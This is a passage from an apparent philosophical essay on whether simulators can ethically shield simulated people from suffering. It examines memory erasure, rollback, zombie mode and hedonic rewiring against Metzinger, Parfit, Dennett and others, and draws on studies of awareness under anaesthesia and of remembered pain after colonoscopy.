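Even one copy per step reduces this to 1 in 1,024 after ten steps. For people who died long ago, the AI may not know whose mind to copy, so it would have to generate possible minds at random and share the work with AIs in other universes. Turchin considers this the same project as resurrecting the dead.

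The proposal assumes that a later moment of experience belongs to the same person as an earlier one if it includes a memory of it, even if the two moments have no physical or causal connection. Someone who thinks that survival requires a continuing brain, or an unbroken stream of consciousness, will say that the AI has created a thousand happy people who have the sufferer's distressing memories but are not the sufferer. Turchin suggests that a sufferer who took these doubts into account might still give the method a 10% to 50% chance of working.

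Even on Turchin's view of identity, this doesn't seem to be a cure. If the original mind faced ten moments of agony before the AI intervened, it still goes through all ten, and the copies add many happy moments. The copies change what the woman should expect, but they don't remove any of the pain. For anyone who thinks each moment of suffering is bad in itself, the method is another form of compensation.

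Turchin takes some of this seriously. An early version of his method created extra copies of the moment of suffering, and he changed it after other people objected. He still lists the danger that copying suffering minds would increase the total amount of suffering, and he wants no AI to adopt the method until it is superintelligent and has proved benevolent. A simulator doesn't need such a method for the people in its own simulation, because it can stop their pain directly.

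### Why not create new, happy people?

Turchin himself raises another objection. Simulating the past would add to the world's suffering and use enormous resources, and the people it produced would need expensive rehabilitation before they could cope with their new lives, so a utilitarian should prefer to create new, healthy people. A shield reduces the suffering but doesn't answer this objection, because people designed for a happy world might not need a shield.

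Turchin replies that we don't treat one another this way. Society looks after disabled and terminally ill people, even though it would be much cheaper to pay surrogate mothers to bear healthy children. People have bonds with particular parents, spouses and friends, and no new person can take their place. He also appeals to Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian thinker who held that the living have a duty to resurrect their ancestors. If the AI brings back only one woman, she will be lonely, and she will have the same duty to her own parents, who will have it to theirs, and so on until everyone who has ever lived is back.

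Cannell reaches a similar conclusion from what people care about. Most people value themselves and their families most, then friends and past contacts, then people who resemble them. So recreating a particular ancestor is better than recreating a vaguely historical person, which is better than recreating somebody generic. When a reader proposed better-designed minds that couldn't suffer, Cannell answered that he would rather have his grandparents in the afterlife than the reader's "better designs".

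The comparison with hospital patients is weak, because patients already exist and have something to lose. One of Cannell's readers argued that a simulator only ever chooses between two new minds, one modelled on someone who died and the other on a better design. Another reader answered that the dead person does exist, in the past, and that people often act on what a dead friend would have wanted. This seems right as far as it goes. A promise to one's grandmother still counts after she dies, and if a simulation could bring her back, she would have a claim that an imaginary, happier woman lacks.

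But that claim depends on getting the right person back. Cannell says that what he knows about his grandfather would probably fill a page. A simulation based on that page might satisfy Cannell without recreating the man who died. Less is usually known about each earlier generation, and Turchin expects that some people in the remote past would have almost random personalities. A medieval peasant generated this way is a new person, to whom nobody owes a resurrection. The simulator has to explain why this new person should live through a famine when another new person could have started life in comfort.

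Turchin's reply is therefore strongest for people who left good records and whom somebody misses. It is a much weaker justification for simulating the whole of history. In *Back to the Future*, Turchin acknowledges that one thing lost by spending resources on past suffering is the chance to create many much happier people.

### What different moral theories would permit

In *Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers reviews the main kinds of moral theory before asking when it is permissible to create a simulation. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, or by the results of adopting a general rule. Deontologists, such as Kant, judge them by duties. Virtue ethicists judge them by the character they show, so a kind act is one that a kind person would perform.

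Chalmers sees few ethical problems in simulating a universe without life, and cosmologists already simulate galaxies without ethical review. Simulating minds is different. He imagines an intelligence agency that creates people with fully simulated brains and tortures them to study their reactions. This is horrific if these people are conscious, and perhaps acceptable if they aren't. Chalmers believes that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious in the same way as the original. If so, a simulated person would matter as much as anyone else, and it would be wrong to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human.

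This explains the appeal of zombie mode, which seems to turn the horrific case into the acceptable one. Chalmers has polled people about a runaway trolley that will kill either one conscious human or five philosophical zombies, and most would sacrifice the zombies. But Chalmers denies moral status only to beings that have no capacity for consciousness and never will have. A man in zombie mode for one night will be conscious again in the morning, so he still matters during the night, and the simulator would wrong him by deleting him then, even if he felt nothing.

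Removing suffering altogether wouldn't make people matter any less either. Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious and have goals but never feel pleasure or pain, and he thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. In *Précis of Reality+*, he concludes more generally that moral status requires consciousness but not pleasure or pain. A simulator who shielded people from all suffering would still need a very good reason to switch the simulation off.

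The theories disagree more about whether to create a shielded simulation at all. A consequentialist who judges single actions would compare it with the alternatives, and might prefer better lives elsewhere to good lives in the simulated past. One who judges rules would ask what would happen if everyone with a large enough computer felt free to run shielded simulations of history, including people who set the threshold carelessly or whose shields didn't work. A Kantian would ask whether the simulator treats the inhabitants merely as means. Resurrecting a woman for her own sake passes this test more easily than simulating her life as entertainment, and blocking her pain doesn't change the purpose of the simulation.

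In virtue ethics, the simulator's motives matter. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, argues in reply to Chalmers that if our world is a simulation, all its badness would appear to reflect its makers' cruelty or callous disregard. A simulator who blocks the worst agonies is less callous than one who blocks nothing, but still chooses to allow the milder pain. Chalmers recommends testing such choices by supposing that we are the simulated people. If we broke an arm and learned that the simulator could have stopped the pain but had judged it too ordinary to bother with, we would reasonably want to know what purpose it served.

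## The case that shielding hides harm or does not go far enough

Critics of shielding make two complaints. One is that some shields leave people suffering and merely destroy the evidence. The other is that nobody should create such people at all, even with a shield that works. Better engineering might resolve the first complaint but not the second.

### Suffering without a witness

If a simulator uses memory erasure on the man with toothache, he comes down to breakfast after eight hours of pain and sincerely says he slept well.

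1. Suffering is bad for a person while they feel it, whether or not they remember it later.
2. Memory erasure and rollback take effect only after the person has begun to suffer.
3. Nothing a simulator does afterwards can change what the person has already felt.
4. Therefore, erasure and rollback leave in place all the suffering that came before them.
5. They do remove the person's memory of that suffering, and so the best evidence that it happened.
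6. Therefore, they hide that suffering without preventing it.

Premise 2 only describes how the designs work, and premise 3 is hard to deny. A defender of erasure therefore has to dispute premise 1, perhaps by pointing to patients who feel pain during a medical procedure and then forget it.

Even if all the premises are true, erasure may do some good. Suppose the memory of that night would have caused the man twenty hours of dread over the following months. Erasing it prevents the dread, but he has still suffered the eight hours of toothache.

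Rollback can do better, because a simulator that stops the run after ten minutes of pain prevents the other seven hours and fifty minutes. The argument then applies only to the ten minutes. But if the simulator's first two attempts to fix the tooth fail, it has to discard three runs, each with ten minutes of pain, and the man goes through half an hour of toothache. Nobody in his world could discover this, because rollback also resets the packet of painkillers and his wife's memory.

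Skipping, zombie mode and hedonic rewiring escape the argument if they work, because there is then no suffering to hide.

A false memory of pain can still do harm. Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, makes this point against Bostrom's suggestion that all memories of suffering might be illusions. People can make themselves suffer by dwelling on past pain, whether or not the memory is accurate. If the simulator skips the toothache and gives the man a false memory of it, he avoids the eight hours of pain but may still go through the twenty hours of dread.

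The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, offers a more exact way to tell which designs prevent suffering. He proposes that a being can suffer only if it meets four conditions:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the pain as its own.
- Some of its states feel bad, in the sense that it wants them to end.
- It experiences these states as simply real, and not as representations that its own mind has produced, so it can't step back from them. Metzinger calls this "transparency".

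He claims only that blocking any one of the four conditions would prevent suffering, not that a being that meets all four must suffer. The table applies his conditions to the night of toothache, assuming that each shield works as intended.

| Design | Condition it blocks | Suffering that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Memory erasure | None | The whole night |
| Rollback | None in the discarded runs | Any pain before the simulator stops each run |
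| Skipping | Consciousness | Distress at the false memory |
| Zombie mode | Consciousness | Distress at the false memory |
| Rewiring the signal | Bad feeling, if no unpleasant signal gets through | Any pain that gets through |
| Rewiring unpleasantness | Bad feeling | Worry about the tooth, perhaps |
| Rewiring mood | Bad feeling, if the mood stays good enough | Anything that still feels bad |

Metzinger also suggests that the smallest unit of suffering is a single moment in which someone has a bad experience and can't help identifying with it. He wants to reduce how often such moments occur, while also taking their intensity into account. By this measure, erasing someone's memory of a painful night the next morning doesn't reduce how much they suffered.

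Metzinger also doubts that people judge their own lives accurately. His *Suffering* (2016) describes small pilot studies with philosophy students in Mainz. For a week, each student's phone vibrated at ten random times a day. Each time, the student decided whether the moment just before was worth reliving forever in an afterlife made up only of moments they had chosen. On average, students accepted 11.8 moments a week, or almost 31% of those sampled, which implies that a typical student answered only about 38 of the 70 signals. When the researchers instead asked whether students would like to relive the moment in this life, the share was a little over 28%.

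The results surprised the students, and many began explaining them away. One said writing a doctoral thesis added more value to life than momentary pleasure did. Metzinger speculates that people evolved to believe an optimistic story about themselves, which keeps them going by hiding how few of their moments they would choose to repeat.

If this is right, ordinary human minds already do something like memory erasure. It would also weaken Turchin's and Cannell's arguments for simulating the past, since both rely on people being glad to be alive. But the studies are weak evidence. Metzinger says that the results can't count as significant and that the students weren't a representative sample. Declining to relive a moment also doesn't mean that it was bad. Hardly anyone would choose to spend part of eternity on a neutral moment, such as waiting for a kettle to boil, and the student who protested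 that most moments are neutral made a reasonable point.

Some simulators might prefer to hide suffering. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary company that is developing an emulated person called Emma and has an incentive to keep her from appearing to suffer. Erasing her memories would be an effective way to do that.

### A moratorium until 2050

Metzinger's main proposal is a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argues that evolution has already caused one "explosion" of suffering on Earth, and that conscious machines could cause another that might be larger, worse and impossible to reverse. More than 108 billion humans have lived, and conscious machines might one day far outnumber the humans alive. Yet at most a few million people, mainly researchers and policymakers, will have had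 any real influence on whether these machines exist and how they feel.

Metzinger's argument depends heavily on our ignorance. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that would apply to computers as well as brains, so nobody can calculate the risk. He thinks it is unethical to take an incalculable risk of this size. He also assumes that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness.

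Promising to use a shield wouldn't exempt a simulator from the ban, because without a theory of suffering the simulator can't know that the shield works. Metzinger wants researchers to find out which of his four conditions engineers can reliably block, and he would lift the ban before 2050 or extend it beyond then, depending on what they learn. He accepts that this research might itself produce the first artificial suffering, or teach malicious people how to cause it.

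One design he offers for discussion is a mind that identifies only with awareness itself and has no sense of being a particular self. Such a mind might be safe from suffering, but it would have no autobiographical memory, so the design would not help someone who wanted to bring back a grandmother. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023), which also discusses the moratorium, raises doubts about whether any mind could keep the useful functions of suffering without suffering.

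Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, replies that Metzinger's argument rests on a category mistake, like saying "the number two is blue", which ascribes a colour to something that can't have one. Krzanowski thinks Metzinger similarly ascribes the capacity to suffer, a property of living creatures, to imaginary machines, then treats those machines as real and calls for a worldwide ban on that basis. Krzanowski would rather read the proposal as a general warning about uncontrolled AI development, a warning he supports.

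This criticism seems misdirected. Krzanowski attributes to Metzinger the claim that every conscious system will suffer, but Metzinger says that some self-conscious beings might never suffer, and describes how to build them. His argument requires only a serious possibility that others would suffer. People often have to act on possibilities about things that don't exist yet, as when engineers refuse to build a bridge because it might collapse.

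The criticism is weaker still against simulated people, since their designers would copy the human brain. Someone who rejects functionalism can deny that the copy would feel anything. But if it is conscious, its resemblance to human beings is a good reason to expect that it can suffer as they do.

Krzanowski's other main objection is that ignorance should encourage careful research, not a ban. He points out that researchers in other advanced areas of AI also don't know where their work will lead. Metzinger distinguishes between accepting a risk for oneself and imposing it on others. A simulated person can't agree in advance to an experiment that creates them.

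Children can't agree to that either, and Krzanowski reports an objection from J. Wolenski that the same argument would forbid having children. Parents know roughly what human lives are like, so the risk they take isn't incalculable in Metzinger's sense. But this reply is awkward for Metzinger because it would also apply to an accurate ancestor simulation. If its inhabitants feel what humans feel, the simulator can estimate how their lives will go from how human lives have gone.

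In that case, Metzinger would have to rely less on our ignorance and more on his assumption that almost all conscious humans have minds that produce more suffering than joy over a lifetime. If he is right, we have a reason not to copy those lives, however well we understand them. But someone who rejects that assumption can accept his warning about strange new minds and still think that a faithful copy of an ordinary life might be worth creating.

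Wolenski also warned that a ban might drive research underground or into the military. *The problem of artificial suffering* (2021), a largely sympathetic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Metzinger doesn't list the kinds of research he would ban, and that the leading AI and neuroscience laboratories would have strong financial reasons to resist a ban. Metzinger himself is pessimistic about politics. He served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, and says the group removed artificial suffering from its final documents mainly because industry lobbyists thought that discussing long-term risks would hurt their marketing.

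The same post also criticises Metzinger for passing over the possibility of an explosion of *good* experiences. If simulated people would enjoy their lives, a ban would prevent those lives along with the bad ones. How much this matters depends on how long the ban lasts. If a civilisation could support a constant number of happy simulated people for a million years, starting in 2050 instead of 2021 would lose about 0.003% of their total years of life. That seems a small loss if the delay is used to find out whether the shields work, but a permanent ban would lose all of those years.

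Some people would accept even a permanent ban on simulating people, because those whose lives it prevents never exist and so can't miss anything, whereas people in a badly run simulation would really suffer. But someone who thinks that a happy life is good for the person who lives it will want a stronger reason never to create one. If simulation can truly bring back the dead, a permanent ban would also deny further life to particular people who have already lived.

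### Would a civilisation that had ended suffering bring it back?

On his website, HedWeb, David Pearce defends his project of ending suffering against an objection drawn from Bostrom's simulation argument. The objection is that if we are probably living in a simulation run by advanced descendants of humanity, they have evidently either failed to abolish suffering or reintroduced it. Pearce answers that a civilisation that had ended suffering would almost certainly never run such a simulation.

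Pearce thinks the idea sounds plausible only because "running an ancestor simulation" is such a bland description. An accurate simulation of the twentieth century would include Auschwitz, and because software is easy to copy, it might include Auschwitz many times over. He expects greater intelligence to bring greater empathy, and finds it inconceivable that beings who understood what it is like to burn alive would choose to make it happen again.

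This argument is against recreating suffering, so a simulator with an effective shield might claim that it doesn't apply. But Pearce also objects that the same computers could run happier lives instead, which applies even to a shielded simulation. Turchin raises the same objection to his own plan. Pearce compares the choice to medicine, where we care for sick children but don't set out to create more of them. He also suspects that our belief that existing life is worthwhile comes partly from status quo bias, a preference for whatever we already have.

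Critics might reply that we can't know what such advanced beings would want. Pearce accepts that we can't rule out motives we don't understand, but says that in that case we have no particular reason to expect ancestor simulations either. The idea appeals to people now because it seems like something that more powerful versions of ourselves would enjoy. (He also doubts that digital computers can be conscious, but sets this aside for the sake of the argument.)

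Lyons (2013), in *Abolition and the Simulation Argument*, agrees that a society with Pearce's values would be morally bound not to simulate our era, because an accurate version would include so much war, bigotry and torture. But Lyons also asks whether that society would have a duty to create vast numbers of simulated people with long, blissful, perhaps immortal lives. An abolitionist who answers yes would consider it a mistake to abstain from simulation altogether. The objection to simulating our era is an objection to historical accuracy, so it weakens as the simulator gives up accuracy to make people happier.

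Lyons also wonders whether creating enough happy people might "statistically reduce" the suffering in the universe. Adding happy people would reduce the average suffering but not the total. If ten people in a hundred are miserable and a simulator adds nine hundred happy ones, the miserable share falls from 10% to 1%, but there are still ten miserable people.

Facal argues that simulators would be benevolent even if they didn't know Pearce's work. He reasons that only a cooperative civilisation could build a simulation on this scale, and that cooperation requires some concern for others. Over time, this concern tends to spread from family and tribe to strangers, and eventually to beings who have nothing to offer in return. As evidence, Facal cites the abolition of slavery, the spread of votes for women, falling rates of violent death and growing concern for animals. He expects simulators to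 have extended this concern further, to conscious simulated people. He concludes that we probably don't live in a simulation, because such simulators wouldn't inflict the widespread suffering we see in our world.

The argument is weakest where it moves from cooperation to kindness towards simulated people. Humans who cheat one another risk punishment or a bad reputation, but simulated people can't punish their simulator. The historical record is also mixed, because societies that have given animals some legal protection still farm them in enormous numbers.

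Facal considers several reasons a simulation might contain suffering anyway. A lone malevolent person might run it, but he thinks one person would lack the resources to simulate a universe. This argument is weaker if ancestor simulations take as little computing power as Bostrom estimates. Or the simulators might need the results to achieve some great benefit, such as preventing a pandemic. Facal answers that they could have used inhabitants who weren't sentient, and that every extra assumption of this kind makes the simulation hypothesis less likely.

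He also suggests that decent simulators would build in an automatic stop in case suffering became unbearable. As one of his reviewers pointed out, our world may not have reached the point that would trigger it. Similarly, a shield might block only pain above a high threshold. Someone with a broken arm can tell that no simulator is blocking all pain, but can't rule out that one would block worse pain.

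Even if Facal is right about most simulators, a few exceptions could make a large difference. In the earlier illustration of Bostrom's argument, about 99% of people were simulated. If moral concern makes only one in a thousand of the interested civilisations go ahead, the share of surviving civilisations that run simulations falls from 0.01 to 0.00001, and the fraction of people who are simulated becomes

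$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.00001 \times 1{,}000{,}000}{0.01 \times 0.00001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1} = \frac{0.1}{1.1} \approx 9\%$$

So widespread benevolence would make it much less likely that we are simulated, but wouldn't rule it out. Turchin and colleagues' reasoning about benevolent AIs implies that if a world in which children die of cancer has a simulator, that simulator is probably indifferent.

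Pearce and Facal mostly predict what advanced civilisations will do, whereas Metzinger says what people ought to do. The predictions could fail without affecting the moral case, because a civilisation might run unshielded simulations out of curiosity and still be wrong to do so.

### Earthquakes as somebody's fault

Some philosophers of religion have reached a similar moral judgement while working on the problem of evil. The hardest cases to explain are natural evils, which no wrongdoing seems to have caused. The usual example is the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, which killed around 12,000 people.

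In *Natural evil*, the British philosopher Barry Dainton suggests that our world may be a simulation designed by members of a technologically advanced society rather than by God. They would have chosen its laws, so its earthquakes and diseases would be their fault. Dainton compares asking why our world contains so much disease with asking why the *Grand Theft Auto* games contain so much violence. On this theory, God permits the disasters because free beings must be able to do wrong, which is also a common explanation of why God permits murder.

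This solution works only if the makers did wrong. If building a world with earthquakes were innocent, the deaths in Lisbon would still be natural evils, and God would still have to answer for them. On Dainton's account, the makers would be just as responsible if they had connected human brains to a machine or built an artificial planet instead of programming a simulation.

Crummett (2020), in *The real advantages of the simulation solution*, argues that the makers might have been malicious, reckless or indifferent. They may not have realised that their creations would be conscious, but they "must have known there was some chance" of it and went ahead anyway. By that standard, a simulator who isn't sure whether software can suffer has no excuse for ignoring the possibility.

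The makers could also offer the excuse that they had no way to leave out the earthquakes. Crummett doubts that the Earth could support life under our physical laws without natural disasters, because the plate movement that causes earthquakes also helps keep temperatures stable. A world with different laws or a different history would presumably have contained different people.

A simulator with a working shield can't use this excuse. It can let the plates move and the buildings fall, and still switch off the experience of a woman trapped under the rubble. The history and the people in it stay much the same. If she dies there, erasing her memory would do nothing for her unless she has an afterlife, because she wouldn't live to benefit from forgetting. Even zombie mode would protect her only from the pain. She would still lose the rest of her life, and her family would still grieve.

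Dainton doesn't conclude that nobody should build simulated worlds. He considers the objection that a good God would never have allowed a technology capable of creating virtual hells. He replies that terrible technologies are already possible in our world, and that most simulated people may well have enjoyable lives worth living. This might be a good reason not to ban simulations, but people whose lives are worth living can still have a legitimate complaint against a maker who could have prevented their agony and didn't.

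Metzinger thinks conscious machines might suffer from learning that their makers foresaw their misery and could have avoided it. They might feel this as an insult to their dignity. A shield that blocked only physical pain would not prevent this kind of suffering, but a simulator could prevent it by making sure that nobody inside the simulation ever found out.

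## Whether pain that is forgotten still counts

If forgetting a pain undid the harm, memory erasure would be the ideal shield, because the simulator could leave history unchanged and erase the memories afterwards. Tkachenko (2024) recommends something similar in *Enforced Amnesia as a Way to Mitigate the Potential Risk* for AI systems that might already be suffering. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so a large language model might have some rudimentary experience, and since people give these systems a lot of tedious work, that experience might be very unpleasant. Tkachenko's remedy doesn't depend on knowing whether the system is conscious. He argues that in every information-processing system we know of, a past experience can affect an agent now only through its memory. So if engineers block access to the memory or keep resetting it, past misery can't cause fresh misery, and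 the system can't maintain the continuous sense of self that may make it prone to suffer.

For this to work on a simulated person, the erasure has to remove more than what the person can recall. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described hiding a pin in his palm when he shook hands with a patient who had severe amnesia. She soon forgot the incident, but later refused his hand and couldn't say why. A simulator that deleted only a man's recollection of a night of toothache might likewise leave him flinching at the sound of a drill. Restoring his whole mind from a copy made before the toothache began would remove the flinch too.

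Even a complete reset at breakfast would spare him only the later dread, not the eight hours of toothache. Resets during the night might do more. Suppose each hour has a badness of 10, with 6 from the pain itself and 4 from the exhaustion and fear of knowing how long it has already gone on. If the simulator resets his mind every ten minutes, so that the pain always seems to have just begun, it might prevent most of the 32 points that come from remembering earlier pain over the eight hours, but the 48 points from the pain itself would remain.

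Frequent resets would also cause problems. The man would forget that he had taken a painkiller and that it was about to work. People can also suffer badly with almost no memory. After a brain infection in 1985, the British musician Clive Wearing could remember events for only a few moments. He wrote in his diary over and over that he had just woken up for the first time, crossing out the earlier entries, and in the early years this distressed him terribly.

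Tkachenko claims only that resets could reduce suffering "due to past memories", which is consistent with all of this. A defender of memory erasure needs the much stronger claim that pain with no later effects doesn't matter. But death erases memory as completely as a simulator could. If only the later effects of pain counted, it would make no difference to a man who dies at dawn whether he spends his last night asleep or in agony, and hospices would have much less reason to give dying patients morphine.

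### Past and future operations

In an exchange on the website AskPhilosophers, Kind and Rapaport (2011) answer a reader whose anaesthetic for a colonoscopy caused complete amnesia. An observer could see that the reader was in extreme pain, but the reader remembered none of it. Amy Kind replies that unremembered pain is still pain. She asks you to imagine being offered $10,000 for an hour of torture, after which a drug will make you forget it. If you hesitate, you seem to accept that the hour would be bad for you. Kind also asks whether $1 million would change your mind. It might, but that would show only that people will suffer for enough money.

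The trouble with this test is that people may feel differently once the hour is over. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known example. A patient needs a safe but extremely painful operation, and he can't have an anaesthetic because he has to cooperate with the surgeon. Afterwards the hospital gives every patient a drug that erases the memory of the last few hours. He wakes up not knowing whether he has had his operation. The nurse knows that he is one of two patients, but not which one. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit would hope to hear that he had suffered for ten hours.

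He would hope for this even though it means nine more hours of agony in his life. Parfit also describes a version without the drug, in which the patient remembers a long period of pain yesterday but not exactly how long it was. Either he had five hours of pain and his operation is over, or he had two hours and will have another hour today. Most people would still hope for the five hours, although the alternative adds up to only three. They would be relieved that the pain is over, whether or not they remember it. Parfit calls this a bias towards the future. Because the preference remains when the pain is remembered, the drug case doesn't show that forgotten pain counts for nothing, or even for less than a tenth as much as other pain.

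The bias largely disappears when the pain is someone else's. Parfit imagines living in exile and hearing that his mother, who is dying far away, faces months of pain that no drug can relieve. A day later he learns that the message had the dates wrong, and that she has already suffered through those months and died. He would hardly be relieved. A simulator is in the son's position, not the patient's. The man with toothache may be glad that a night he can't remember is behind him, but his gladness gives the simulator no reason to think the night did him no harm.

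The timing of the simulator's choice also matters. At ten in the evening, before his tooth starts to hurt, the man would want the simulator to prevent the pain rather than just erase the memory of it in the morning, for the same reason that he would hesitate over Kind's $10,000. By breakfast he may not care which it did, but only his evening preference can guide the choice between shields, because by breakfast nobody can change what happened. Perhaps it is perfectly rational to stop caring about a pain once it is over, but if the simulator only erases the memory, the man is still in pain at three in the morning.

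### Curare and an amnesia drug

In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978), reprinted in his book *Brainstorms*, Dennett considers forgotten pain during surgery. In the 1940s some doctors mistook curare, an arrow poison that paralyses the muscles, for a general anaesthetic. Their patients lay still through major surgery but complained afterwards that they had felt every cut. Most were infants and small children, which may be why the doctors didn't believe them. Doctors changed their minds only after one of them volunteered to take curare in a carefully designed test.

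Dennett then imagines adding a second drug, which has no effect for some hours and then wipes out all memory of them. Patients would be in agony on the table, unable to show it, and would wake up with no complaints. Most people, he thinks, would reject this mixture as a substitute for anaesthesia even if it were cheaper and safer. He had met a few who said they would take it without a qualm, and he suspected they had been misled by a philosophical theory that ties pain too closely to behaviour. A better reason to take it would be that real anaesthetics often killed people and the mixture never did. It might then be sensible to choose the agony, but only to stay alive.

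Doctors had already blurred the line between forgetting pain and not feeling it. Dennett found the phrase "obstetrical amnesia or analgesia" in a pharmacology textbook, as if the two were much the same thing. A prominent anaesthetist told him that when staff thought a patient might have been awake during surgery, they sometimes gave scopolamine, which can cause amnesia, "to get us off the hook". This may have spared some patients a terrible memory, but scopolamine doesn't relieve pain, and it came too late to help with the surgery itself. The practice was also dishonest, and it illustrates the complaint that erasing memories hides suffering.

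A patient's stillness and lack of memory are weak evidence that ordinary general anaesthetics differ from Dennett's mixture, because anaesthetists routinely add a paralysing drug and several of the drugs they use cause amnesia. Dennett relies instead on what anaesthetics do in the brain. They suppress the reticular formation, a part of the brainstem that arouses the cortex. Signals from the wound still reach the cortex, but they die out instead of spreading, so the brain never finishes interpreting them. Dennett thinks this interpretation is normally necessary for pain, so he concludes that general anaesthetics do prevent pain.

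His account allows for a kind of forgetting that would prevent pain. He mentions the researcher Brazier's suggestion that anaesthesia may work through continuous amnesia, in which the patient loses each moment as it passes, before the brain can recognise it. On this theory, there is no pain unless the brain recognises it. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett went further and argued that over a fraction of a second there may be no fact about whether somebody had an experience and instantly forgot it, or never had it.

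If this is right, a simulator that erased quickly enough would prevent pain. Erasing in the morning would be too late for the man with toothache. By then he has spent eight hours groaning, pacing and complaining to his wife, so his brain has certainly recognised the pain.

### Patients who answered and then forgot

Since the 1970s anaesthetists have been able to look for patients like Dennett's. As *General Anesthesia* explains, asking people after they recover misses a great deal, because they seldom remember what they experienced. In the isolated forearm technique, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm before giving the paralysing drug. The cuff keeps the drug out of that hand, so it can still move, and the anaesthetist asks the patient to squeeze. Researchers who take the squeeze as a sign of awareness call the state "connected consciousness", meaning consciousness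 of the outside world.

In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), Robert Sanders and colleagues tested whether 260 anaesthetised adults at six sites could respond to commands. Shortly after the breathing tube went in, 12 patients (4.6%) squeezed a hand on command, and 5 of the 12 squeezed again to report pain. When the researchers later questioned 253 of the patients, none could recall anything from the operation. A British national audit, which relied on patients' memories, found accidental awareness in only about 1 in 8,000 operations that used a paralysing drug. The first rate is several hundred times the second, though they come from different kinds of study.

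Younger patients respond more often. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) describes a study in which Richard Lennertz and colleagues tested 338 people aged 18 to 40 in ten hospitals. Of these patients, 11% responded to commands, and about half of those who responded indicated that they were in pain. Nobody remembered the commands, though one patient clearly recalled the surgery. To check whether patients were merely twitching at the sound of a voice, the researchers also used a nonsense sentence. Thirteen patients responded only to the command, and four responded only to the nonsense sentence. The difference is only just statistically significant, so some of the responses may have been only twitches.

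Combined results from studies that looked at other stages of anaesthesia show much higher rates. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a 2026 review, reports a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point while being anaesthetised or during the operation.

The meaning of the responses is less clear. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, points out that these patients rarely move their free hand to alert anyone, usually moving it only on command. Lightly anaesthetised patients with no paralysing drug may jerk when the surgeon cuts, but none of the 300 patients across two trials moved in response to a command. Pandit suspects that partial paralysis rouses the brain, because the brain sends signals to move and gets no feedback that the body has moved. If so, the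 technique may partly create the state that it detects. He declines to say whether the movements are signs of consciousness.

Squeezing a second time to report pain seems to be more than a reflex, since the patient has to understand the question. But a yes-or-no answer can't show whether the patient had a sore throat or was in agony. Both studies also tested patients just after intubation, so their results don't show how the surgery itself felt. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* adds that responding, having an experience, remembering it and reporting it later depend on different processes, any of which can fail while others work.

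That is enough to undermine the common inference from "I don't remember anything" to "nothing hurt", but it doesn't show that forgotten pain is bad. Pandit notes that patients in forearm studies show no later trauma, but we should expect that whether forgotten pain is harmless or the harm was over before they woke up.

### Remembering a colonoscopy

People can also remember being in pain but misjudge how much they felt. In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (1996), the doctor Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having a procedure to break up kidney stones. The patients rated their pain every minute during the procedure and judged the total pain afterwards. Their judgements closely matched how much pain they had reported at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. The length of the procedure made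 hardly any difference, although some colonoscopies lasted many times as long as others.

Suppose a colonoscopy hurts at level 5 for nine minutes and at level 8 in the tenth. The pain levels for each minute add up to 53, and the average of the worst and final minutes is 8. If the doctor then leaves the instrument in place for three more minutes of level 2 pain, the total rises to 59, but that average falls to 5. The patient has felt more pain but will probably remember the procedure as milder.

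Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman tested this in *Memories of Colonoscopy* (2003), a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor prolonged the procedure by leaving the tip of the instrument still for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what usually came before. These patients rated the final moments at 1.7 out of 10 on average, against 2.5 for the others, and the whole experience at 4.4 against 4.9. They were also somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy, which could save their lives. So a doctor might reasonably impose a little more discomfort to give a patient a better memory of the procedure.

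The effect is small, and these patients remembered the procedure, so the trial doesn't show what total amnesia would do. Ratings also can't settle whether pain as felt matters more than pain as remembered. But the studies do show that felt pain can increase while remembered pain decreases. A simulator could make the man with toothache remember a better night by adding a ninth hour of mild aching. If outsiders compared simulators by asking people in the morning how they had slept, they would rank that simulator above one that hadn't added the extra hour of pain.

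### The seconds before a rollback

Rollback leaves far less pain to forget, because the simulator stops the run soon after the pain begins. Suppose it takes 2 seconds to detect an episode of pain, and half of all reruns fail to prevent it. The person always goes through the first 2 seconds. There is a 1 in 2 chance of another 2 seconds, a 1 in 4 chance of 2 more after that, and so on. On average each episode leaves

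$$2 \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots\right) = \frac{2}{1 - 0.5} = 4 \text{ seconds}$$

of pain. A life with 1,000 episodes then contains 4,000 seconds of it, a little over an hour. Over 100 billion lives, which is about how many Bostrom assumed for an ancestor simulation, this comes to $4 \times 10^{14}$ seconds, or about 13 million years.

All these figures are guesses, and the table shows how much depends on them.

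| Time to detect pain | Reruns that fail | Pain per episode | Pain per life | Pain in 100 billion lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 10% | 2.2 seconds | 37 minutes | 7 million years |
| 2 seconds | 50% | 4 seconds | 67 minutes | 13 million years |
| 2 seconds | 90% | 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 63 million years |
| 0.2 seconds | 50% | 0.4 seconds | 7 minutes | 1.3 million years |

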